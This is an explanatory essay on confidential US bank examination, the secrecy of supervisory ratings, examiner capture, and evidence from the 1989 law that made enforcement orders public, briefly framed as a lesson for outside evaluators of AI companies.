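# Confidential bank supervision and examiner capture, and what they imply for evaluators inside AI companies

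## How banks are examined in private

Government agencies supervise banks by inspecting each one to see whether it can pay its depositors, controls its risks and obeys the law, and by telling it what to fix. Regulation, by contrast, means writing rules for all banks. In the United States, the inspectors are government employees called examiners, and most of what they find stays secret. Their reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related material are confidential supervisory information (CSI), which a bank may not disclose without legal authorization.

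The secrecy of bank examinations is older than most of the law around it. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces it to a time when examiners counted the cash in the vault and a rumour could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and can bring down even a sound bank. Besides preventing runs, secrecy is traditionally meant to encourage candour, because examiners believe that managers will talk freely about a bank's weak points only if the conversation stays private. Tahyar, a lawyer for large banks and a critic of the system, accepts that financial stability justifies some of the secrecy but thinks that much of it shields the agencies from public accountability.

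Because bank examinations are confidential, outsiders such as shareholders, depositors and most members of Congress cannot see whether an examiner was strict or lenient with a bank unless the bank fails, somebody leaks, or a court or congressional committee obtains the papers. In 2026, AI companies brought in outside evaluators on somewhat similar terms, giving them close access but limiting what they could publish. The history of bank examiners is evidence of what can happen to people in that position.

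### Who examines whom

Which of three federal agencies supervises a bank depends on who granted its charter, the licence to operate, and on whether it belongs to the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined, and it insures deposits at banks of every kind. A large banking group can therefore have OCC examiners in its main bank and Federal Reserve examiners in the parent company. State authorities also supervise state-chartered banks, and the FDIC and the state often take turns examining the healthier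 ones. Until 2011, a fourth federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised savings associations.

### One examination, from the first call to the order

Federal law lets examiners see every record and question every employee of a bank. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a public chapter of its staff manual, describes the process in detail. For a small, healthy state-chartered bank, an FDIC supervisor telephones management to announce the examination at least 90 days before it starts. Six to eight weeks before the start, the examiner-in-charge, who leads the team, talks with management about the bank's business and risks to settle the scope of the work and what information to request. The request covers items such as policies, audit reports, board minutes, financial data and loan reports. The team reads as much of this as it can away from the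 bank. Examiners can arrive without notice only with a regional director's approval, and the FDIC intends this mainly for banks already in trouble or deteriorating quickly.

On the first day at the bank, the team meets the senior managers. It then goes over the findings of the previous examination, reviews loans, discusses the doubtful ones with management and tests a number of transactions. The FDIC wants examiners to test the bank's own audit and control work, where that work is adequate, instead of duplicating it. Once tests show that the bank's systems are reliable, examiners can often base their conclusions on its internal reports. This saves a great deal of labour, but it makes the examiners' view of some risks only as accurate as the bank's own measurements.

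Examiners tell the bank's management their main findings before the examination ends, so that management can supply missing facts or correct mistakes. At the exit meeting, they go through every deficiency and recommendation that will appear in the report. Any rating they mention there is tentative, because the regional director or a delegate must approve it. Examiners should generally consult the regional office before telling a bank that they plan to propose a poor rating, but they don't need to do so for a good one. These meetings let a bank correct an examiner's errors, but they also give it a chance to persuade examiners to weaken a correct finding.

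The report of examination then goes to the board of directors, and each director signs a page confirming that they have reviewed it. The bank's copy remains the FDIC's property. If the bank makes more copies, it should collect and destroy them afterwards and record that it did.

Examiners may raise minor points only as spoken suggestions. For a serious problem, they issue a supervisory finding, which is a written demand that the bank fix it. This usually takes the form of a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a term that now also replaces the FDIC's "matters requiring board attention", according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The procedure for issuing MRAs was itself partly hidden until August 2026, when the OCC first published its internal policy on them, together with a new rule on when examiners may use them, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and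 Consistency* (2026).

That rule, which the OCC and the FDIC explain in the Federal Register (2026), takes effect on 2 November 2026. It allows an MRA on either of two grounds. One is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, and the agencies intend to use it only for violations of substance, such as repeated ones, those that cost customers more than a trifle, or self-dealing by insiders. The other is imprudent conduct, and here the examiner has to establish two things:

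- the practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation; and
- it has already done material harm to the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, to do such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, the FDIC's reserve for repaying depositors.

The agencies set no numerical threshold for "material" and leave it to the examiner's judgment, which must rest on objective facts and sound reasoning. In their example, an examiner during 2022 could have regarded a large rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable, and a bank's exposure to one could have been grounds for an MRA. If a concern falls short of the test, the examiner may still raise it as an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards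 through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

FDIC staff follow up on the report by contacting a healthy bank about midway between examinations and asking, among other things, about its progress on open findings. Examiners discuss those findings with management again at the next examination. The agencies concede in the Federal Register that examiners have often kept an MRA open long after the bank had fixed the problem, to confirm that the fix lasted. The number of open findings is therefore a poor measure of how many problems a bank has failed to address.

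If a bank does not comply, the agency can take informal action or issue a formal enforcement order. Informal actions, such as a resolution by the bank's board or a memorandum of understanding with the agency, normally stay secret. Enforcement orders are legally binding and, since a 1989 statute, normally public. Agencies can order a bank to cease and desist from a practice, impose daily fines and, in the FDIC's case, end its deposit insurance. Before 1966, according to Tahyar, supervisors relied on private persuasion, backed by threats to revoke a bank's charter or insurance, but they did not carry out those threats.

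Agencies need stronger grounds to issue an order than to issue a finding, which matters when judging examiners. A bank must act on an MRA, but the agencies state that failing to do so is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the most common legal ground for an order. To establish such a practice, they have to show that material harm is likely or has already happened. "Likely" is a higher bar than "could reasonably be expected", the standard for an MRA. A breach of law or of fiduciary duty can also support an order. But if a bank fails to act on a finding for two years, while remaining profitable and breaking no law, the examiner may have little basis for seeking an order. Some commenters on the draft rule objected that it would stop the agencies from stepping in early. The agencies answered that the lower bar for MRAs is meant for early intervention. That bar does let them demand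 action early, but it leaves open how they would enforce the demand.

### Small banks and the largest ones

The FDIC must examine each bank it supervises on site at least once every 12 months. It can extend the interval to 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets if the bank is well capitalized, has good ratings, is not under a formal order and has had no change of control in the past year. At most banks, examiners arrive as a team, work through their procedures, rate the bank and leave when they finish.

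Examination continues throughout the year at larger, more complex or riskier banks. The FDIC describes a yearly cycle of targeted reviews, each covering one area, with constant monitoring in between. A dedicated examiner-in-charge, who may have a permanent staff, leads the work. After each review, the bank's board and management receive a supervisory letter with the findings. A report at the end of the cycle combines these findings and gives the bank's ratings. The largest banks have resident examiners, who are assigned to one bank continuously and often work in its offices.

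The two methods have different weaknesses. A visiting team can miss what happens in the year after it leaves. A resident examiner can notice a change in the bank's business within weeks and knows whom to ask about it. But the resident works for years beside the people whose decisions he or she judges, and needs their cooperation to do the job.

### The CAMELS rating

Every full examination ends in a set of numbers. The agencies adopted a common rating system in 1979 and added its sixth component in 1996. The initials of the six spell CAMELS:

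- capital adequacy: whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses, given the risks it runs;
- asset quality: how likely its loans and investments are to go bad;
- management: how well directors and managers identify and control risk;
- earnings: whether profits are sufficient and dependable;
- liquidity: whether the bank can find the cash to meet its obligations;
- sensitivity to market risk: how far changes in interest rates and other market prices would hurt it.

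Examiners rate each component from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and give the bank as a whole a composite rating on the same scale. To set the composite, they weigh the components according to the bank's situation rather than averaging them, and give special consideration to management. In May 2026 the agencies proposed deleting the instruction to give management special consideration, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). The ratings also depend on more than the accounts, so a bank that holds more capital than the law requires can still get a 3 for capital if its risks call for more. The FDIC's manual defines the current composite ratings as follows.

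| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisory response | Prospect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with minor weaknesses at most | Routine | Most able to withstand a downturn |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound; moderate weaknesses that the board and managers can and will correct | Informal and limited | Stable |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; management may lack the ability or will to fix them in time | More than normal supervision, possibly an order | Unlikely |
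| 4 | Serious financial or managerial deficiencies that nobody is resolving | Close attention, in most cases an order | A distinct possibility |
| 5 | Problems beyond management's ability or willingness to control | Ongoing attention; the bank needs outside help at once | Highly probable |

The bank's board and senior managers learn the rating, as do the agencies that help supervise it. According to Tahyar, the agencies did not at first tell management the rating.

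The downgrade from 2 to 3 is the serious one. A small bank goes back to being examined every year instead of every 18 months. The FDIC gives the chief executive a letter, usually at the exit meeting, that calls on the bank to stabilize its risks and forbids material changes to its balance sheet, such as fast growth, unless the regional director has no objection. The bank also pays more for deposit insurance, because the FDIC sets premiums by risk, partly using the ratings. The FDIC puts banks rated 4 or 5 on its "Problem List" and keeps their names secret too.

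A poor rating does the most harm to a bank's merger plans. Tahyar describes a "penalty box" in which supervisors use unpublished rules of thumb to keep poorly rated banks from expanding or buying other banks. According to an account she cites, one rule is that a bank rated 3 for management cannot have a composite rating better than 3. The published definition is less strict, since it generally allows a bank with a composite rating of 2 to have component ratings as weak as 3. If that account is right, examiners have applied a stricter test than the one in their manual, but outsiders can't check because the ratings are confidential supervisory information (CSI). Either way, a bank planning an acquisition has a strong reason to resist a downgrade, so an examiner who proposes one can expect an argument.

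### The law behind the secrecy

CSI rests on several rules. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, but its Exemption 8 excludes matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. That wording, which Tahyar says the banking agencies wrote themselves, covers much more than the examination report. However, the exemption only permits an agency to refuse a request and does not require the bank to keep anything secret.

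The duty comes from the agencies' own regulations, which declare the documents to be government property. The OCC (2019) reminded banks that, without its written permission, they may not disclose or describe any part of an examination report, any MRA or any supervisory correspondence, including their own replies. There are exceptions for directors, officers, the parent company, lawyers and auditors. By 2005, some insurers were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings before they would sell liability cover for directors and officers. In the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS forbade banks to comply and asked state insurance commissioners to help end the practice.

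Both documents carry a threat of prosecution under section 641 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a felony to steal or knowingly convert a record or "thing of value" of the United States. The legal basis for this threat is disputed. A federal statute makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal an examination, but no statute explicitly forbids the bank from doing so. In *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, Gannon, Steele and Tahyar trace the agencies' claim to own examination reports back to at least 1943. The agencies added the claim to their disclosure rules in 1967, and the OCC added the reference to section 641 in 1974, both without explanation. The agencies later extended the claim to everything under Exemption 8.

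They base their case against the threat on three prosecutions. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the fraud statutes protect the government's property but not its exercise of regulatory power. The Justice Department then conceded in *United States v. Blaszczak* that confidential regulatory information was neither "property" nor a "thing of value", and the federal appeals court in New York agreed. *United States v. Aytes*, the closest of the three to banking, was the prosecution of an FDIC employee who had taken copies of banks' plans for their own winding-up. The trial judge thought the agency had lost only the thumb drives that held the files, and the government moved to drop the case after *Kelly*.

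This is persuasive but does not settle the matter. None of the three defendants was a bank that had published its own rating, section 641 mentions any "record" as well as any "thing of value", and an appeals court in New York does not bind the rest of the country. The OCC itself has proposed to strike the language on criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*. Comments on that proposal, and on a similar one by the FDIC that would let banks share more CSI with business partners, closed on 5 October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Until a final rule replaces the old one, a bank employee who is considering disclosing a rating still has to take the threat of criminal penalties into account.

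Lawsuits fall under a different rule, the bank examination privilege, which judges created rather than Congress. It protects supervisors' opinions and deliberations from disclosure to the parties in a case, on the ground that examiners and bankers would speak less freely if a plaintiff's lawyer might later read their exchanges. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it. It does not cover bare facts, and a judge can override it if a party's need for the documents outweighs the harm of releasing them. A shareholder who sues a failed bank may therefore obtain documents that a newspaper could not get by request, though only after a court fight with the agency.

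### What outsiders can still see

A good deal about a bank's condition is public. Each bank files a quarterly call report, which contains its balance sheet and income statement, and anyone can look up a standard performance report that compares the bank with its peers. The holding company's filings, listed banks' stock-market disclosures, private rating firms' grades, and enforcement orders are also public. Much of this information became public late. The FDIC did not release call reports until 1972, and then only on request and for a fee.

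Private firms try to work out the secret rating from such material. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* describes several of these firms, including one that had the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a client because the SEC has no access to the official ratings. Kroll Bond Ratings studied failed banks and picked out the nine financial ratios that best predicted closure. Others checked the FDIC's quarterly total for the assets of banks on the Problem List for jumps the size of a particular bank. Bert Ely, a bank consultant, thought an outsider could probably get within one notch of the true score. Nobody could reproduce the management component, and some analysts left it out.

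Outsiders can estimate how much capital a bank has and how bad its loans are, but secrecy keeps them from learning the examiner's opinion of the managers, the findings the examiner issued, and what the bank did about them. They would need this information to judge the examiner.

Listed banks face a further difficulty because securities law requires them to tell investors anything material to the value of their shares, and a regulator's private demand that a bank rebuild its risk controls may be material. Banks usually disclose the underlying fact, such as a loss or a weak control, without saying that an examiner raised it. According to Tahyar, they also increasingly ask the agency for permission to disclose a memorandum of understanding that investors ought to know about. She regards the conflict between secrecy and disclosure as unresolved. Her best example is holding companies with wider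 powers, which must be both "well capitalized" and "well managed". A company that stops being well managed typically has to accept limits on its business in a secret agreement with the Federal Reserve. A study of 60 such companies between 2005 and 2017 found that nearly all told investors they were well capitalized, but many did not mention whether they were well managed. An investor who noticed the omission could suspect a bad rating but could not be sure of it.

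### Capture, deference and four explanations

Capture is a persistent bias in a supervisor's decisions toward the interests or outlook of the firms it supervises. Examiners may favor banks because they hope to work for one, and an agency may favor banks because it needs the fees they pay. After some years, an examiner may also come to see risk much as the bank's managers do, without expecting anything in return. Deference means yielding to the firm's view in a single decision, and it may be a sign of capture or have another cause.

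Deference to a bank's managers can also be correct. Managers know their own loans better than an examiner does, and an examiner who drops a finding after seeing new documents has done the job properly. Deference can also be official policy. The OCC and the FDIC state in the Federal Register that one aim of their new rule is to leave boards and managers more room for their own business judgment. Examiners who hold back under that rule are following instructions, whatever one thinks of how their superiors arrived at it. To show capture, one needs a pattern of leniency in the bank's favour and some reason to believe that a supervisor without the same ties would have decided differently on the same facts.

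Critics of secrecy disagree about what it hides. Gannon and colleagues, who write that their policy views usually differ, leave open whether supervisors working in secret are captured by the banks or pursue their own aims at the banks' expense. So when an examiner did not act and a bank got into serious trouble, capture is only one of four explanations to test, and each would leave different evidence.

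- The examiner did not see the problem. Neither the report nor the working papers mention it.
- The examiner saw it and reasonably waited. The papers describe the problem and give a reason for patience that was sound on what people knew at the time, such as a repair under way with a date for its completion.
- The examiner saw it but lacked authority or support. There is a draft finding or a request for action that a superior refused or left lying, or a legal threshold that the facts did not meet.
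- The examiner saw it and yielded to the bank. A finding grew softer, or disappeared, after the bank objected and without any new facts.

The four can overlap. When a regional director gives in to a bank and overrules the team, the examiner lacked support and the agency yielded. Which description fits depends on whose conduct is being judged. Trust can also lead to blindness, because an examiner who takes a bank's internal reports on faith may never find the problem, and the records will look like those of an honest mistake.

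The papers that would distinguish the four are themselves CSI, and many are not kept. The FDIC instructs its examiners to keep only final documents and delete earlier versions. It also generally discourages them from keeping working papers beyond one examination cycle, except in cases such as banks rated 3 or worse. Comparing a draft with the final text would show whether a finding had been softened, but at a bank with good ratings, where an examiner who had yielded would be hardest to detect, the draft has probably been deleted.

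## The 1989 law that made enforcement orders public

In August 1989, a new federal law required the agencies to publish their enforcement orders, which they had generally kept secret until then. *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) compares what the agencies did in the years before and after. This is the nearest substitute for rerunning a bank examination in public to see whether the examiner would have been stricter, which nobody can do. The results test an old argument about how publicity affects banks, depositors and supervisors.

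### The argument for secrecy

Besides the two traditional reasons for secrecy, preventing runs and encouraging candour, its defenders claim that the public would misread what examiners write.

A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects a run has good reason to withdraw first. Mathewson (1986), in *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, retells a story from a 1908 banking journal. A newspaper falsely reported that an employee of a New York bank had run off with a large sum, and that accountants were working there at night to find out how much was missing. The employee was on sick leave, and the supposed accountants were workmen repairing the fixtures. Depositors rushed to withdraw, though the bank survived. Mathewson takes the story as evidence that the fear of publicity has some foundation, but depositors might have stayed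 calm if they'd had a trustworthy public source to check the report against.

The Treasury made the claims about candour and misreading in an affidavit quoted in *Overby v. United States Fidelity & Guaranty Co.*, a 1955 appeal over whether a court could obtain a national bank's examination reports. The Treasury said that the Comptroller of the Currency depended on information banks supplied in confidence, and that managers would hesitate to supply it if a court might later see the reports. It also said that the reports mixed important criticisms with negligible ones, and that outsiders who couldn't tell them apart would harm the bank. The Treasury was an interested party, but bankers and supervisors were still saying much the same half a century later. Richard Spillenkothen, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve who helped develop the CAMELS rating, told American Banker in 2009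 that supervision works best when bankers feel free to share information.

Others American Banker interviewed disagreed about what publishing ratings would do. Supervisors had long argued that depositors would flee a bank that slipped from a 3 to a 4. Kevin Jacques, a finance professor, expected money to move even from banks rated 2 to banks rated 1. Karen Petrou, who runs a financial consultancy, thought such pressure was healthy because a bank that lost its 1 would work hard to get it back, like a student whose grade average had dropped. Both sides expect depositors to react, but they disagree about whether a weak bank could repair itself before too much money left.

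### The loans that Washington published in 1932

Mathewson's example of true information doing harm comes from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender to troubled banks. The Hoover administration set it up in early 1932, after more than two years of bank failures, and at first it kept its loans confidential. That July, Congress passed a relief act, and in August the Clerk of the House of Representatives began to publish the names of borrowers. People disputed at the time whether the act required this, and President Hoover maintained that he had been assured the names would stay secret.

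Atlee Pomerene, the RFC's chairman, called the publication "the most damnable and vicious thing that was ever done", a remark that opens Butkiewicz's *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic*. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz largely agreed with him in their 1963 history of American money. According to Mathewson, they wrote that runs often followed publication, banks in need became reluctant to borrow, and the RFC could no longer slow bank failures.

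Publication plausibly discouraged borrowing, because a bank could stay off the list by not asking for a loan. It is harder to show that publication caused the runs. Banks that borrowed from an emergency lender were already weak, and some would have faced runs even if their names had stayed secret. The RFC may also have become less effective because loans can't rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts.

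The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen if supervisors published ratings today. Only troubled banks appeared on the RFC's list, so being named was bad news, whereas a list of ratings would include every bank and show that most were sound. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, and depositors lost part or all of their money when a bank failed, as Butkiewicz notes in a separate history of the RFC. Most household depositors now have much less reason to run, but companies and others with balances above the insurance limit still have reason to.

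### Why a bank might stop telling the truth

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, turned the claim about candour into a theory in 2008. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) restates it without the mathematics. An examiner can't see everything in a bank and relies partly on what the bank reveals. A bank that admits to a problem faces the supervisor's response. If the supervisor then publishes what it learned, the bank also faces the market's reaction, such as higher borrowing costs.

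An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a bank's choice. Suppose a bank finds bad loans that its examiner has not noticed. If the bank admits to them, it must do corrective work costing $2 million. If it hides them, there is a one-in-four chance that the examiner finds them anyway and imposes penalties and repairs costing $12 million. If the findings become public, the market's reaction costs the bank another $4 million. The bank's expected costs are then as follows.

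| | The bank admits to the bad loans | The bank hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Findings stay secret | $2 million | ¼ × $12 million = $3 million |
| Supervisor publishes findings | $2 million + $4 million = $6 million | ¼ × ($12 million + $4 million) = $4 million |

Under secrecy, honesty costs the bank $1 million less than hiding its problem loans, but under publication it costs $2 million more. Publication reverses the comparison because an honest bank pays the extra $4 million for certain, while a bank that hides its loans pays it only if the examiner catches it. To make honesty cheaper again, the supervisor would have to find more than three in eight such problems by itself or raise the penalty above $20 million. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that publication leaves a supervisor with either worse information or higher costs.

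A healthy bank has no bad loans to hide, so the theory predicts that publishing enforcement orders makes examiners lose information mainly about the banks they most need to understand. It also predicts that the loss shrinks as examiners get better at finding problems without the bank's help, and disappears if they can find them all.

Prescott's theory also explains why the law has to stop banks, as well as agencies, from publishing ratings. If banks could choose to publish their ratings, those rated 1 would. Investors would then assume that any bank that didn't publish was rated 2 or worse, so banks rated 2 would have a reason to publish, then those rated 3, until only the weakest banks kept their ratings secret. Allowing banks to publish would therefore have almost the same effect as requiring them to.

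Other economists have extended the argument in different directions. Yaron Leitner weighs the same trade-off in the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks* (2014), and Kleymenova and Tomy cite him for the point that banks facing dearer funding or a run will cooperate less. Goldstein and Sapra, in a 2014 review of whether supervisors should publish stress tests, list further costs:

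- banks may find it harder to share risks by lending to one another;
- bank managers may make worse decisions in order to look good on the published measure;
- markets may overreact to the news;
- traders may stop doing their own research on banks, so that supervisors learn less from market prices.

They still favour publishing stress-test results, because they think the gain in financial stability outweighs these costs.

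### What the theory leaves out

In the numerical example, the examiner who learns of the bad loans makes the bank fix them. If the examiner does nothing, the bank's candour protects nobody. Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge in a footnote that publication might push a supervisor to act early, which would reduce the deposit insurance fund's losses, and that a full analysis would have to account for the supervisor's own incentives. They suggest auditing supervisors after a bank fails.

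In *The Information Age*, Nader blames secrecy for the cost of the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of savings associations, also called thrifts, became insolvent during the 1980s. Supervisors left many of them open, and their losses grew until taxpayers had to pay billions of dollars. Nader thinks a few reporters and public-interest groups would have raised the alarm years earlier if they had seen the examination reports. That is a guess, and he concedes that the press did not cover the agencies very vigorously in those years. Spillenkothen made a similar objection about the 2008 crisis, arguing that the public would not necessarily have found in supervisors' ratings anything the supervisors had missed.

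His objection applies only to problems that examiners missed. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in early 2009 that supervisors had identified weaknesses in banks' risk management but had not demanded improvements. In such cases, the public could compare the date of the finding with the date of any action, without having to discover the problem itself.

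### How enforcement orders became public

In 1984, Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, collapsed, costing the FDIC $1.1 billion. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, wanted depositors and investors to help discipline banks, and in 1985 the agency proposed publishing its enforcement orders. It received 768 comment letters, of which 57 supported the idea. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and the proposal stalled.

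In August 1989, in response to the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). It required each federal banking agency to publish its final enforcement orders and any later changes to them, including their termination. These orders were the last stage of supervision, usually reached after persuasion had failed, and the law left all earlier stages confidential.

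After August 1989, an agency that lifted an old, secret order had to publish a notice naming the bank and the date of the original order. Kleymenova and Tomy had asked the FDIC and the National Archives for the secret orders without success, so they used around 200 of these notices to identify banks that had received orders in private. They kept only severe orders. They looked no further back than 1985 because orders typically lasted two to four years, and most earlier ones would have ended before the law took effect. Their sample for 1985 to 1997 contains 1,105 banks that received an order and 920 similar banks that did not.

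### What supervisors did once their orders were public

According to the 2019 draft, after the law a bank was about five times as likely to receive an order in a given quarter as a bank of the same size and financial condition had been before it. The agencies also acted earlier in a bank's decline, when its capital had fallen less abruptly and fewer of its loans had gone bad.

They also relied more on numbers that outsiders could check. For three such measures, the table shows the draft's comparison of how likely a bank at the 75th percentile was to receive an order relative to one at the 25th.

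| Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, as a share of assets | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Non-performing assets (mostly loans in default) | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Return on assets (profitability) | about 1 | 0.76 |

Before 1989, a bank's capital barely affected its chance of receiving an order once the other measures were taken into account. Afterwards, a bank with plenty of capital was only about half as likely to receive one as a bank with little. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* summarizes a later draft, for which Kleymenova and Tomy added secret orders from 1983 and 1984, copied by hand in the National Archives. In that draft, the figure for non-performing assets rises from 1.48 to 1.75, half the increase in the earlier draft. The direction of the shifts stayed the same, and *Observing Enforcement*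 (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the version published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, still reports more orders, earlier action and more weight on public signals.

The orders also grew 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate and took another five and a half years of schooling to understand, according to Chicago Booth. These changes suggest that officials were protecting themselves against criticism and that some of the extra strictness may have been for show.

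### Other explanations for the change

The savings and loan crisis was at its height around 1989, and the same law also gave the agencies more resources and heavier penalties. Any of these could have increased the number of orders even if they had stayed confidential. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for such effects. They replaced the crisis years with a later period, 1994 to mid-1998, and got similar results. The law also still made a difference after they accounted for how closely supervisors were likely to be watching a bank. In a later version of the paper, *Observing Enforcement* (2021), they found that neither the crisis nor competition from thrifts explained the change. But they conceded in the 2019 draft that they couldn't completely rule out the effect of the extra resources.

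A 1991 law required supervisors to take certain steps, some of them public, once a bank's capital fell below fixed levels. The 2019 sample includes orders issued under this law, so some of the new weight on capital may reflect a legal duty. The law does less to explain why bad loans and profits also came to matter more.

The best evidence that publicity itself mattered comes from differences in local newspaper coverage. The new laws applied in every county, but some counties had more newspapers for their population. In the later draft that Chicago Booth describes, supervisors after 1989 were 40 percent more likely, relative to the period of secrecy, to issue orders in counties with high news circulation, and they acted 31 percent faster there. More resources or a national crisis would not obviously produce that pattern, but it could still arise if those counties differed in some other way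 that began to matter around 1989.

An order that an agency issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 left no public notice, so the 2019 draft undercounts orders from the years of secrecy and probably overstates the increase. The archive records from 1983 and 1984 fill only part of this gap. The data also omit informal actions in both periods. If the agencies began issuing orders in cases they would once have settled privately, the number of orders would rise even if supervision as a whole were no stricter.

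The 2019 draft reports that banks farther from a supervisor's field office were more likely to receive an order. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this to supervisors spending more time negotiating with nearby banks, and so reaching the point of issuing an order less often. Those negotiations may have fixed the problems, or familiarity may have made the supervisors too patient, and we can't tell which from the number of orders.

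The study also can't settle whether banks became less candid, because nobody recorded what bankers told examiners before and after the law. Supervisors may have relied more on public numbers because they wanted grounds they could defend in public, which is Kleymenova and Tomy's reading. But examiners would also have had to rely on the published accounts if banks had begun to hide their problems, as Prescott's theory predicts. Even if banks stayed as candid as before, that would be weak evidence about the effect of publishing ratings or reports. A bank facing an order has often stopped cooperating already, so publishing the order could do less to reduce its candour.

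### Depositors left, and more banks failed

The law gives a better test of the fear of runs, because deposits appear in each bank's published accounts. In the 2019 draft, deposits at banks under a public order fell by 3 to 7 percent relative to deposits at banks under a secret one, depending on how Kleymenova and Tomy matched the banks. Over the three years after a public order, uninsured deposits fell by about 25 percent relative to those at banks under no order, and insured deposits fell by 15 percent, though insured customers had little to fear from a failure. Local newspapers covered only about one order in ten, and deposits fell much further at the banks whose orders they covered.

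These are serious losses, but they came too slowly to look like the panics of the 1930s. Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that most of the money went to other banks in the same or surrounding counties, and that deposits came back in the years after the order ended. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, followed individual accounts at one distressed bank day by day. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from the regulator, and deposit insurance reduced the outflow. A bank with mostly insured deposits can probably survive the publication of an order, but one that depends on large uninsured accounts is in much greater danger.

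Banks under public orders reduced their bad loans more than banks under secret orders had, and in most comparisons they also built up more capital. But according to Chicago Booth, banks that received an order after the law were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than those that received one before it, and they failed nearly nine months sooner.

Defenders of secrecy can take this as proof that publishing the orders drove depositors away and caused banks that might have recovered to fail. Critics can answer that the agencies had stopped keeping hopeless banks open, and that closing an insolvent bank nine months earlier saves the insurance fund money. The savings and loan crisis had shown how expensive such delays could be. Gaps in the data may also exaggerate the difference, since a bank that failed under a secret order before August 1989 would have left no later notice of termination and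 would be missing from the 2019 sample. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how many of the failed banks could have been saved, which the published results do not show.

### How much a rating tells, and for how long

Publishing ratings would go much further than publishing orders. It could help investors, because ratings contain information that investors don't already have, but that information ages quickly. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 2001) found that examinations turned up facts about banks that took several months to show in the prices of their bonds. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors' assessments of large bank holding companies generally predicted future performance less well than market prices did,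 except when the assessments rested on a recent inspection. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) found that once a rating was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model that used only banks' published accounts was usually better at predicting which banks would fail.

Many small banks go 12 to 18 months between examinations, so a published rating would often be out of date. A saver who saw a 2 from the previous spring might feel safer than the bank's current accounts justified. This supports the Treasury's old worry about misreading, although the Treasury feared that the public would be too alarmed. Printing the examination date beside the rating would reduce the problem, which should be smaller at the largest banks because they are examined continuously.

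Some reformers would publish only part of what examiners produce. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) calls for releasing specific aspects of the ratings, partly because outsiders can't otherwise judge whether examinations are timely and robust. According to ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested that large banks themselves disclose examiners' significant findings, such as concerns about weak controls, and add their own explanation. This would reduce misreading, because the bank could put a criticism in context. It wouldn't address the concern about candour, because in Prescott's model the bank bears the market's reaction whether it or the supervisor releases the bad news.

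### The stress tests of 2009

In the spring of 2009, during a financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published its judgment of individual banks that were still open. It had tested the 19 largest, each with more than $100 billion in assets, to see whether they had enough capital and reserves to survive a further severe shock. The results named each bank, gave its projected losses, and showed which banks were short of capital. No run on the 19 banks followed, although investors were already frightened and publishing the results was reckless by the reasoning behind confidential ratings.

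That outcome counts against the strongest form of the run argument, which holds that any official bad news about a large bank is too dangerous to publish. But the stress tests came with a remedy that ordinary examinations lack. A bank that fell short had to raise more capital, and the government would provide it if private investors would not. Depositors therefore learned of the weakness and the remedy at the same time. Prescott and Slivinski, writing as the results came out, saw no conflict between publishing them and keeping routine examinations secret, because the stress tests were meant to reassure investors and only publication could do that.

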